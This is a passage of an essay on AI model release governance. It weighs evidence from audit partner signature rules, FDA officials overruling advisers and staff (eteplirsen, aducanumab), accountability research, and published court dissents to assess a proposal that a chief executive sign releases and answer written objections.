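Auditing provides better evidence because researchers can compare thousands of similar audits. An accounting firm checks a company's accounts each year, and one of the firm's partners leads the audit. Britain made these partners sign their reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies in the first year under the rule with the year before, and with matched companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe. They measured abnormal accruals, among other things. Accruals are the gap between the profit a company reports and the cash it takes in, and they depend partly on managers' estimates. Researchers estimate the normal level for a similar company and treat the rest as a possible sign of manipulation.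 After the rule, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies met an earnings target that managers often try to reach. Auditors objected to something in the accounts more often, and audit fees rose.

The year before the rule took effect coincided with the height of the financial crisis, and comparing British companies with foreign ones corrects for that only if the crisis affected both in the same way. Later studies of the rule disagree. Min Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, looked at companies that had only just met a target, which have the most reason to adjust their figures, and found no significant change. Liu could reproduce the decline that Carcello and Li found, but only without controls for other ways of managing earnings. S. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts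 had better information after the rule, partly because audits had improved. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared Britain with four European markets that already required signatures, and found that earnings manipulation rose. Because the results depend so much on method, the British evidence supports at most a modest belief that signing helped.

The US considered the same rule. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, suggested that signing could itself affect a partner's behaviour. Accounting firms objected that partners would face more lawsuits. The board eventually settled for a separate form naming the partner, which the firm files within 35 days of the audit report first appearing in an SEC filing. It chose the form partly to limit partners' legal exposure, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval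 of Proposed Rules* (2016).

*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested the American rule, which began on 31 January 2017. It compared audit reports signed between that date and 29 June 2017 with the same companies' audits a year earlier, using samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies. Abnormal accruals had fallen and fees had risen. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) also reported better audits and higher fees in the first year.

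However, Cunningham and colleagues then added two comparison groups. The first was companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posted a record of it online. The second was companies that had received their audit reports just before the rule began. If the rule had improved audits, the companies it newly affected should have improved more than either group. On eight of nine measures, they showed no statistically significant extra improvement. The exception was that they recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the first group, but showed no clear difference from the second.

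A study can miss a real effect if its sample is too small. The American results were consistent with anything from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014 in abnormal accruals, measured as a share of a company's assets. The British estimate was a fall of 0.041, so the American rule probably had less than half the effect on abnormal accruals reported in Britain.

| | UK signature rule | US naming rule |
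| --- | --- | --- |
| What changed | The partner signs the audit report | The firm names the partner on a separate form |
| When the name appears | With the report | Up to 35 days after the report is first filed |
| Existing pressure on partners | Lower risk of lawsuits | Class actions and strict oversight |
| Effect on abnormal accruals | −0.041 (Carcello and Li) | Between −0.019 and +0.014 (Cunningham and colleagues) |

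One explanation for the gap is that signing makes partners more careful but being named doesn't. A British partner personally signs the report, while an American partner is named on a form they may never handle. Dutch evidence counts against this explanation, since partners there must also sign and researchers found no substantial change in audit quality. Another explanation is that American partners were already so exposed to lawsuits and regulators that being named added little. Cunningham and colleagues could not separate these two explanations with their data. The British estimate may also partly reflect the financial crisis.

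An AI company's chief executive is already famous, so publishing the name would add even less than it did for American auditors. But chief executives who release AI models face far less inspection than auditors do, and courts have barely begun to decide who is liable when a model causes a disaster. If existing pressure on auditors explains the American result, a signature could change behaviour more at an AI company. If the act of signing itself makes people more careful, the chief executive has to sign the document that contains the objections before the launch.

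Naming partners can also have effects that a first-year study misses. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson (2024), in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, studied what happened when an American company had to correct its published accounts. Shares in other clients of that company's audit partner fell by 0.86 percentage points more, on average, than those of other companies affected by the news. Investors evidently use the names to follow a partner's record, which gives partners a reason to protect it. But a partner builds up that record over many audits, and investors eventually find out about some of the mistakes. A release signatory makes too few decisions a year to build up a comparable record.

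### When accountability helps people think

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of psychological research, found that having to justify a judgment improves it only under certain conditions. Before deciding, people need to know that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and will judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. Under these conditions, people look for flaws in their own reasoning before others can point them out.

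Other conditions can make accountability useless or harmful. People who know what their audience wants tend to provide it. People who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it, and those who will answer for results may stick with a failing plan to justify it. In a 1987 experiment, Tetlock and Jae Il Kim showed participants some of a person's answers to a personality test and asked them to predict the rest. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Those who were told only after reading the answers did not show this benefit.

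Most of these experiments involved students who had no money or career at stake. Cunningham and colleagues summarise research on auditors, which suggests that greater pressure can make professionals more cautious and lead them to do more checks without necessarily finding more errors. In a release decision, that would delay releases and block safe models without reducing the number of missed hazards.

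A chief executive who has announced a launch date is already committed to it and knows that investors want the model released. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that such a person will write polished replies to the dissents without seriously reconsidering. Halden, the invented company, had chosen 1 March as its launch date before its reviewers saw the evidence on 15 February. It should have waited for the dissents before setting a date. Halden could also have an outside auditor review the replies, with someone else choosing the auditor after the signing so that the signatory could not write to suit a known reader.

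The best-known experiment on signatures no longer counts as evidence. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In their field study of 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top appeared to report about 10% more mileage. In 2020 the original researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate the effect, including in a laboratory study with 1,235 participants. The next year, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Both versions of the form had a signature, so even genuine data could not have shown whether signing itself makes people more honest, and the retraction doesn't show that it has no effect.

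### Rare disasters and late penalties

Fear of punishment can do little to make a signatory careful about catastrophes. Suppose a chief executive personally gains $1 million by launching on time, and the launch carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster that a delay would remove. After a disaster, the chief executive has a 30% chance of being penalised, five years later. If the chief executive discounts the future at 10% a year, a penalty five years away counts for about 62% of its size. The penalty would have to be about $5.4 billion to outweigh the $1 million, which is more than most people could pay.

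A five-year wait for a penalty is realistic, since TSB's executive waited that long for his fine. In 2020, Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, permanently banned a partner from signing audit reports because of a 2014 audit (*Final Decision Notice*, 2020). After a large enough catastrophe, a penalty might never come. A harsher penalty would mostly give the company a more convincing scapegoat.

Faster and more frequent checks would give a signatory a better reason to be careful. The board could have an outsider examine every release file within a month, even if nothing had gone wrong, and penalise the signatory for ignoring a dissent or misstating a test result. Such failures are far more common than catastrophes and much easier to prove. The rule against anyone else signing in the signatory's place also matters. Before the Challenger launch, a manager at the company that made the shuttle's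 booster rockets refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and his superior signed it instead.

A randomised experiment could test whether the signature itself has any effect. Researchers could assign experienced AI executives and safety staff to four groups and give them realistic release files, some with a hidden hazard. In the first group, a committee would decide without naming anyone. In the second, an official would decide and the researchers would publish that person's name afterwards, as in the American audit rule. In the third, the official would sign before the release, and in the fourth, the official would also have to answer written dissents before signing. All four groups would see the same dissents, so that none had better information.

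The researchers would count both missed hazards and false blocks, since a group could catch every hazard by refusing every model. They would need about 290 hazardous files in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of hazards caught. They would need more if the same people judged several files. No company releases enough models to provide that many, so the files would have to be simulations, without the pressure of a real launch date or real investors. A regulator could test the signature rule under some of that pressure by introducing it at different companies on randomly chosen dates and planting a few known flaws in the models they test, as long as somebody removes the flaws before launch.

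## Does an official who can overrule advisers decide well? The FDA's record

AI companies release too few frontier models for anyone to study a large number of release decisions, but drug approvals are far more common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long let one official decide on each new drug. It keeps written objections from its staff and, for some drugs, asks outside experts to vote in public, but the official can overrule them all.

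### Who decides on a new drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends its trial results to the FDA. A division that specialises in the disease reviews them together with statisticians, pharmacologists and other staff, who each write up their conclusions. The director of the office above that division then usually decides, as the "signatory authority". Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, describes this arrangement for neurology drugs, on which he was normally the signatory. The signatory can approve the drug or send a "complete response", which rejects the application in its present form.

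Before deciding, the FDA can convene an advisory committee. Most members are medical and scientific experts from outside the agency, and others represent patients, consumers or industry. The law requires these meetings to be open to the public, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). Members usually vote on a question the FDA has written, such as whether the evidence supports approval, but the vote doesn't bind the agency.

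### How staff objections enter the file

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, governs the file on every significant FDA decision. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, the file must contain the recommendations of the employees who handled the matter, and must reveal "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". Anyone who has worked on the matter may add a signed memo with their own views. Nobody may alter or remove a finished document, so an author who changes their mind has to write a new one. Staff generally keep access to the file, so a dissenter can check that the memo is still there.

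An AI company could adopt most of this unchanged. The FDA's drug centre (CDER), which handles most medicines, adds its own rules in *Equal Voice* (2010, last revised in August 2025). The centre must designate one decision-maker for each decision. Staff should put their views and reasons in the file whether or not they disagree with anyone, and the decision-maker must write a memo explaining the decision and how they considered any differences of opinion. The policy also forbids retaliation. It lets the decision-maker give some disciplines more weight than others, as Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication, noted in its headline *CDER “Equal Voice” Policy Does Not Mean Equal Weight In Decision-Making*.

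The policy aims for what it calls alignment, in which people agree to support a decision even if they recommended a different one. Most organisations need something like this to act. But if a release file recorded only that a reviewer had "aligned", the board would not know whether they had objected, so an AI company should record support for a decision separately from agreement with it.

Staff who still disagree can appeal to one manager after another, up to the director of the drug centre. Whoever decides the appeal should also become the signatory for the drug, so that the person who rejected the objection signs the approval. In the most serious cases, an employee can go straight to the director, before the director has ruled, and ask for a review panel with one member chosen from a list the employee provides. The panel has up to 35 working days to advise the director.

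After that, only the FDA's commissioner can hear an appeal. Under agency-wide rules (FDA, 2009), a board led by the chief scientist has 60 days to examine the case, and the commissioner must decide within 90. The board and commissioner check whether the centre followed its procedures, considered the relevant evidence and gave the objector a hearing. They don't have to decide whether the objector was right. Work on the drug continues during the appeal unless the centre director, who may have made the decision under appeal, decides that the appeal raises a substantial question of public health and that waiting would do no harm.

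### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which advisory committees voted. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by refusing a drug they had supported.

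Daval and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They studied 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. In the 298 cases where they could compare the vote with a decision, the FDA's action matched the vote 88% of the time. When the two differed over a new drug, the FDA had usually approved the drug after the committee voted no.

The results conflict mainly because the researchers tracked the FDA's actions for different lengths of time. Zhang's team counted what the FDA had done within a year of each vote, while Daval's main figures cover FDA actions up to November 2022. Daval and colleagues also published one-year figures for new drugs, which can be compared with Zhang's.

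| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Decisions that matched the vote | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was the more cautious | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

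The right-hand column leaves out eight votes that a committee later replaced with a new vote. After one year, the FDA was more cautious than its advisers in 73% of disagreements, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found. Most of those differences were only delays, because the FDA later approved nearly every drug its advisers had supported. Meanwhile, some companies whose drugs had received a negative vote may have come back with better evidence. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one.

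An approval two years after a negative vote, perhaps supported by a new trial, isn't really an overruling. The eight approvals within a year of a negative vote are closer to overrulings, and they make up about one in eight of the negative votes. At roughly that rate, the invented signatory in the earlier error calculation would do no better than a single reviewer. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports another count, by the consultancy 3D Communications, which found only six approvals against a negative vote between 2017 and 2022.

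The 88% agreement rate is also high partly because committees and the FDA both say yes most of the time. If the FDA had approved the same number of new drugs by lottery, its decisions would still have matched the votes in about 62% of cases. The actual rate is well above that, so the votes and the decisions are clearly connected, but this could be for several reasons. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may predict its decision, or that the agency may arrange the committee to favour the answer it wants. The FDA also chooses which drugs go to a committee.

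An official's agreement with advisers does not show that a decision was good. Judging a decision to overrule them requires finding out later whether the drug worked. In 2019, advisers voted 8 to 5 that the FDA should wait for a larger trial before deciding on selinexor, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA approved it without waiting. The trial later showed that the drug, combined with an existing treatment, delayed the disease's progression. The official's power to overrule probably got a useful medicine to patients sooner.

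### Voting at the same time

Until about 2007, committee members voted one after another, so most knew how some of their colleagues had voted before casting their own votes. Members now vote simultaneously, usually by pressing a button, and then each explains their vote aloud. Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa found that unanimous votes became less common after the change.

One would expect this if some of the earlier unanimity came from members following each other. If ten members vote independently and each has a 90% chance of voting yes, all ten will vote yes only about 35% of the time. If later voters copy earlier ones, unanimous votes will be much more common but will carry little more information than the first few opinions. This could mislead the official making the decision, because Zhang and colleagues found that whether the FDA disagreed with a committee tended to depend on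 how united the committee was.

The six rules for a signatory don't deal with this problem. Halden's five reviewers had a week to respond, so four of them could have waited to see what the head of biological testing wrote. An AI company should collect every reviewer's statement before sharing any of them with the other reviewers. Reviewers could then discuss the statements and record any change of mind in a second document, leaving the first in the file.

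### Eteplirsen: a centre director overrules her reviewers

About one boy in 3,600 has Duchenne muscular dystrophy. These boys make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die before they are 40. In 2015 a company called Sarepta asked the FDA to approve eteplirsen, a drug Sarepta hoped would help about 13% of patients produce a shortened but partly working form of the protein. The disease had no approved treatment at the time.

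The evidence for eteplirsen was thin. Sarepta's main study had 12 patients, and a 2013 paper had reported large increases in dystrophin that both sides of the later dispute came to regard as unreliable. By then, many families believed that the drug worked. Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, interviewed people on both sides and reconstructed what happened next in a memo, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016).

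Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, told Borio's board that she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014. She had reviewers join her at six to twelve meetings with patient groups, often with sick boys and their parents in the room. One reviewer called the meetings "intimidating".

On 25 April 2016, the advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but the company must confirm the benefit in a later trial. The consumer representative and the two patient representatives cast three of the six votes in favour.

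Ellis Unger, who would normally have signed the decision, and the whole review team also opposed approval. According to Unger, Woodcock told them on 4 May, before she had seen drafts of their final reviews, that she had reached a different conclusion. They urged her to wait for results from another study. In June she asked Sarepta for those results and told the company that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four working days if the results showed a meaningful increase in dystrophin.

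The new results were disappointing. Dystrophin in 12 patients had risen by an average of about 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level, depending on the method of calculation. Woodcock and Unger agreed that the increase was real but disagreed about whether it was likely to help anyone. Unger thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level, while Woodcock rejected that threshold, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. The law allowed both views because it didn't define "reasonably likely".

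Woodcock told the committee that drug reviewers try hard to avoid approving ineffective drugs but give little thought to the opposite mistake of refusing effective ones. With a fatal disease, patients suffer from that mistake and have little say in the standard. She thought accelerated approval had to tolerate more uncertainty, because otherwise it would be the same as ordinary approval. Unger replied in his appeal that a weak drug could give families false hope and lead them to abandon other treatments. He also feared that approval would lower the standard for later drugs and make it look as if political pressure guided the FDA.

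By July, the reviewers had stopped trying to change Woodcock's mind. When she circulated a draft of her decision, Unger corrected some facts but didn't contest the conclusion. One reviewer knew the scientific literature she cited very well and could have challenged her reading of it, but told the board that Woodcock seemed to have already decided. She completed and signed her memo on 14 July, two days before Unger, her main critic, finished his. In it she wrote that she had read Unger's memo. She told the board that she already knew his views, and she had told the team the week before signing that she had read their updated memos.

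Unger appealed on 18 July. Borio's board found that Woodcock had considered the evidence and given Unger enough opportunity to make his case, so it didn't recommend sending the decision back to her. But it pointed out that nobody at any level had formally reviewed whether Unger was right about the science. It encouraged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to do so himself or convene a panel of experts.

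On 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock. Pink Sheet reports that he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. He also found that she had not given in to pressure from patients, the public or the press, according to BioPharma Dive, another trade publication. Three days later, the FDA announced the approval, required Sarepta to run another trial, and published the memos.

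The reviewers' objections had some effect. Woodcock obtained better data before deciding, and anyone could compare her reasoning with Unger's in the published file. The file also showed that she had told Borio's board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that it might run out of money for research without an approval. But the better data supported the reviewers, and she approved the drug anyway. At least two members of the review team left the FDA or were leaving after the dispute and outside pressure.

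Later events didn't settle who was right. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Unger later resisted approving golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug, but that another official, Peter Stein, granted the company's appeal. Stein also criticised Sarepta for failing to carry out eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. An AI company that releases a model on condition that more evidence follows should set a date for ending access if that evidence hasn't arrived.

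A reviewer in Unger's position today would face much the same problem. The drug centre's director still has the last word on the science, and later appeals mainly cover procedure. An AI company's board could avoid this weakness by asking an outside expert to judge the disputed technical point, rather than only checking that the signatory had replied.

### Aducanumab: approval for a reason nobody had voted on

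Four years later, the same advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The company had stopped its two large trials in March 2019 after an early analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data then suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked the committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

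On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab for a different reason. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency used accelerated approval because it concluded that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. An FDA official had told the committee the previous November that the agency was not relying on amyloid in this way, so the members had never voted on the reason for approval. The agency's statisticians had opposed approval in writing. Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, signed the approval letter, and the centre's director, Patrizia Cavazzoni, supported the decision.

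Three committee members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He also co-authored the Daval study, which is a reason to be a little careful with its interpretation, though its counts come from public records.

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated the approval, and their staff reported in December 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over one year. The agency and the company also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review.

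By the time of that report, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had limited coverage of the drug to patients in approved studies, and several large hospital systems had declined to give it. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Because the trial ended early, it can't show whether the committee was right about the drug. The committee's narrower judgment, that the evidence it saw was too weak, has held up well.

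The public disagreement mattered because people outside the FDA could act on it. Knowing that the agency's own advisers were unconvinced, doctors, hospitals and insurers could make up their own minds. Under the six rules, only an AI company's board would automatically receive the file. Customers deciding whether to give a new model access to their computer systems wouldn't know that anyone had objected.

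In both cases, the official's final reasoning included arguments that some critics had no real chance to answer. The committee hadn't voted on amyloid as grounds for approval, and the eteplirsen reviewer thought some of Woodcock's arguments were new when they appeared in her draft. Daval and colleagues found a wider pattern in which the FDA rarely reconvened its advisers before approving a drug they had voted against. If a release signatory's main reason changes, the signatory should have to send the new one to everyone on the list and wait for new statements.

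### When the FDA stops asking

An official who doesn't want a public disagreement can avoid holding a vote. Daval and colleagues found that drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% between 2011 and 2021. Avoiding criticism may be one reason for the decline, but meetings also take a lot of time, and the pandemic disrupted the agency's work.

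The decline later resumed. The FDA held 38 advisory committee meetings of all kinds in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026). George Tidmarsh, who ran the drug centre for part of 2025, wanted to end meetings about individual drugs but still consult committees on general issues, according to a news report reposted by POZ, a health magazine. He argued that the meetings were redundant because the FDA now published its letters refusing approval. Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter, replied that those letters reflect the FDA's thinking, while committee discussions reflect that of outside experts. The same distinction applies to an AI company that publishes its reasons for a release but not the objections.

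The FDA also disagreed with its advisers more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that, by the investment bank Jefferies' count, the agency went against three of seven votes (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven votes are too few to prove much, since three or more disagreements would happen about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate were still 16%. The fall in meetings is much stronger evidence of change.

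Committees began meeting again in spring 2026 after a nine-month gap (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*). In June, one of them unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had refused to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). Committees aren't always the more cautious side. In July, another panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had made the issue part of his agenda.

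The last stage of the appeals process has also become less secure. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that Brenner is to lead the agency in that role for the second time, and that some analysts expect it to have no full-time chief for the rest of Donald Trump's term. An employee who appeals against a centre director's decision would need the support of an acting commissioner, whom the White House can replace without asking the Senate.

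The six rules are stronger than the FDA's practice in one respect, because a signatory can't skip the objections for an inconvenient release. But a company could avoid the rules by describing a new model as a minor update. It should write down in advance what counts as a release, and someone other than the signatory should settle doubtful cases.

### Judging someone else's product

The FDA judges drugs that companies make and sell. It collects fees from those companies, but it doesn't lose any sales when an official refuses a drug. If an approved drug later kills people, the official who approved it may have to explain the decision to Congress, whereas patients who might have benefited from a refused drug are harder to identify. This may be one reason the FDA was more cautious than its advisers in most early disagreements.

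An AI company's chief executive has the opposite incentives, since the company bears the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a bad release. The FDA's record of following its advisers is therefore a poor guide to how often a chief executive would do so. A chief executive with the same freedom would probably overrule advisers more often to release a model than to hold one back.

Woodcock's remark about Sarepta's finances shows how a regulator's job differs from a chief executive's. Borio thought the remark deserved the commissioner's attention, because a regulator is supposed to judge whether a drug works, regardless of whether its maker can raise money. A chief executive is supposed to consider the company's finances, so nobody would find it strange if a release file mentioned them.

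Dissenters at the FDA and at AI companies are also in different positions. Unger's pay didn't depend on Sarepta's success, and he could appeal to an official above Woodcock. A safety researcher at an AI company often has a stake in the launch, and if the chief executive signs, only the board could hear an appeal. The FDA's experience is also a reason not to assume that outside approval of AI models would solve the problem, since Woodcock was an outside regulator and overruled the people who had studied the evidence most closely.

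## Does publishing dissent weaken decisions or silence people? Courts and central banks

The public could read Ellis Unger's objections to eteplirsen because the FDA released its file. Many courts routinely publish dissents with their rulings. A judge who disagrees with the outcome of a case can sign one, though it has no legal force.

Publishing dissent might weaken a decision, since people may be less willing to accept a ruling that some of the judges thought was wrong. It might also silence people who would have objected in private. Courts have tried making more or less of their disagreement public for over two centuries, but the best evidence on candour comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose policymakers learned in 1993 that the public would read what they had said in closed meetings.

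### What a dissent does

Judges on an appeal court usually see a dissent in draft, so the judge writing for the majority can repair a weak argument or answer the criticism before the ruling comes out. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) looked for signs of this in 446 US Supreme Court opinions from 1963, 1980 and 1990. In cases with oral argument and a signed opinion, after controlling for the importance of the case, a dissent was associated with about 1,000 extra words in the majority opinion if the majority mentioned it. If the majority ignored the dissent, the difference was under 300 words and could have been chance. Longer opinions aren't necessarily better, but majorities do seem to put effort into answering dissents.

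A dissent can also clarify the limits of a ruling. If the dissenters warn that the ruling would permit some wider abuse, the majority may reply that it covers only the case at hand, and lawyers can quote that reply later. But Epstein and her co-authors point out that a dissenter who exaggerates a ruling's scope to show how harmful it is may make the ruling more significant.

Finally, a dissent preserves an argument for people who come later. In 1940, the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to let a Pennsylvania school district expel two Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to salute the flag. Only Harlan Fiske Stone dissented. Three years later, the Court overruled that decision 6 to 3. Three justices who had voted against Stone changed sides, and two new justices joined them.

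Few dissents are as influential as Stone's. In the sample Epstein and colleagues studied, 206 cases had exactly one dissenting opinion, and the Supreme Court never cited 175 of those dissents. It cited the 206 dissents an average of 0.24 times each, compared with 7.8 times for the majority opinions in the same cases. A court can adopt an argument without citing its source, so citations understate the influence of dissents, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

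A dissent in a lower court has a more immediate reader: the higher court deciding whether to hear an appeal. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 9.0% of appeals when a judge below had dissented and 1.7% when nobody had. Hard cases attract both dissents and further review, so the dissent may not account for the whole gap, although studies that control for other factors also find an effect. This is the paper's most useful result for an AI company, because a busy board can use dissents to decide which release files to read closely, even though a dissenter may have little hope of persuading the signatory or of being proved right years later.

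### How three courts treat disagreement

In the US Supreme Court's first decade, the justices often gave separate opinions. John Marshall, chief justice from 1801, persuaded them to issue a single opinion for the Court, which he usually wrote. This gave a weak new institution more authority, but it also hid much of the justices' disagreement. The economist Ellen Meade (2005) cites research on the late 1800s that found a dissent rate of 9% in the Court's official decisions and 40% in the justices' private votes. Some justices may have changed their minds after the private vote, but it is unlikely that all the dissenters did. Dissent became common only after about 1940. Between 1952 and 2008, 62% of the Court's cases had at least one dissent.

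Germany's Federal Constitutional Court opened in 1951, and for nearly 20 years its judges could not publish dissents. A law of December 1970 allowed signed dissents and gave new judges a single 12-year term, so they would not need anyone's support for reappointment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes one judgment and keeps the votes secret. This can weaken the reasoning, because a judge who needs colleagues' agreement may cut or blur the passages they dislike, and no dissent explains what is missing. But when a case raises a new point of law, an independent adviser called an advocate general usually publishes a signed opinion before the judges decide, and the judges are free to reject it. The people entitled to object to an AI release are more like the advocate general than the judges, since they advise and someone else decides.

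### The judicial trilemma

Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *The Judicial Trilemma*, explain why these rules differ. They interviewed current and former judges at four international courts and argue that no court can maximize independence, accountability and transparency at the same time. Independence means judges can decide without fear of punishment. Accountability means somebody, usually a government, can decline to give a judge another term. Transparency means outsiders can see how each judge voted.

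The argument is that judges lose independence if the government can refuse to reappoint them and the court publishes each judge's vote. The government then knows whom to punish, so a judge who wants another term has a reason to vote the way the government would like. The court can prevent this by hiding the votes, which makes it less transparent, or by ruling out reappointment, which makes it less accountable.

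| Court | Judges' terms | Are individual positions public? | What the court has least of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | No, members who disagree stay anonymous | Transparency |

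Germany made the choice that the trilemma recommends to a court that wants open dissent, since it gave up reappointment at the same moment.

The trilemma is only a tendency. Hillman (2017), in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, notes that the trilemma measures accountability by the length of judges' terms and whether they need reappointment, but that there are other ways to put pressure on a judge. Anonymity did not protect Seung Wha Chang, a member of the Appellate Body. In 2016 the United States blocked his second term because it disliked reports he had helped to write. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes a contributor's examples from Latin America, where protective rules failed in Colombia and Venezuela when governments or criminals were determined to apply pressure, while courts in Costa Rica and Argentina kept some independence despite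 strong accountability.

The trilemma is a problem for a company because the six rules put a reviewer's name on a dissent and send it to a chief executive who can normally dismiss that reviewer. The reviewer is in the position of a judge on the International Court of Justice, but without the nine-year term. Removing names would not hide who dissented at Halden, so the company has to weaken the chief executive's power over reviewers' jobs. The requirement for board approval before anyone dismisses or demotes a reviewer is therefore essential to the design.

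### What dissent costs a judge

US federal judges serve for life, so nobody can punish them for dissenting by ending their careers, yet they still avoid it. Epstein and colleagues, including Richard Posner, who was an appeal judge, call this "dissent aversion" and explain it by weighing a dissent's benefits against its drawbacks. Writing a dissent takes time and makes work for the majority, who may resent the criticism and be less willing to join the dissenter's opinions in future.

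In a sample of 1,025 published decisions from the federal appeal courts, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was not, a difference of 41%. Most of that gap remained after the researchers allowed for the type of case and the court's workload. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as about 20%, which doesn't match its own tables.)

Only about 8% of those decisions had a dissent, compared with about 60% at the Supreme Court. Appeal judges usually sit in threes and the Supreme Court has nine justices, so some of the gap comes from having more people who might disagree. Suppose each of *n* judges independently favours the appellant with probability *p*, and a fraction *d* of disagreements produces a published dissent. The chance of a dissent is then

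*d* × [1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*].

If *p* is 0.7, three judges disagree in 63% of cases and nine judges in 96%. The difference in panel size alone would make dissents about one and a half times as common at the Supreme Court as in the appeal courts, but they are more than seven times as common. On these assumptions, appeal judges publish about one disagreement in eight, while the justices publish about five in eight. The Supreme Court also takes harder cases, so the true difference in willingness to publish dissents is probably smaller.

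Workload seems to affect dissent rates a lot. Across the appeal courts, 10% more cases per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower. In the early 1980s, Congress split the largest of these courts in two, and the dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. A heavier caseload explained the fall better than the court's smaller size did. Judges in a smaller court sit together more often and so have more reason to avoid conflict, but the number of judges had been almost as low for most of the period before the split.

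A head of testing who is already preparing for the next model has the same reason to write "no objection". A company that wants real dissents has to give reviewers time to write them. Halden's reviewers had a week, which is short if they were also doing their ordinary jobs.

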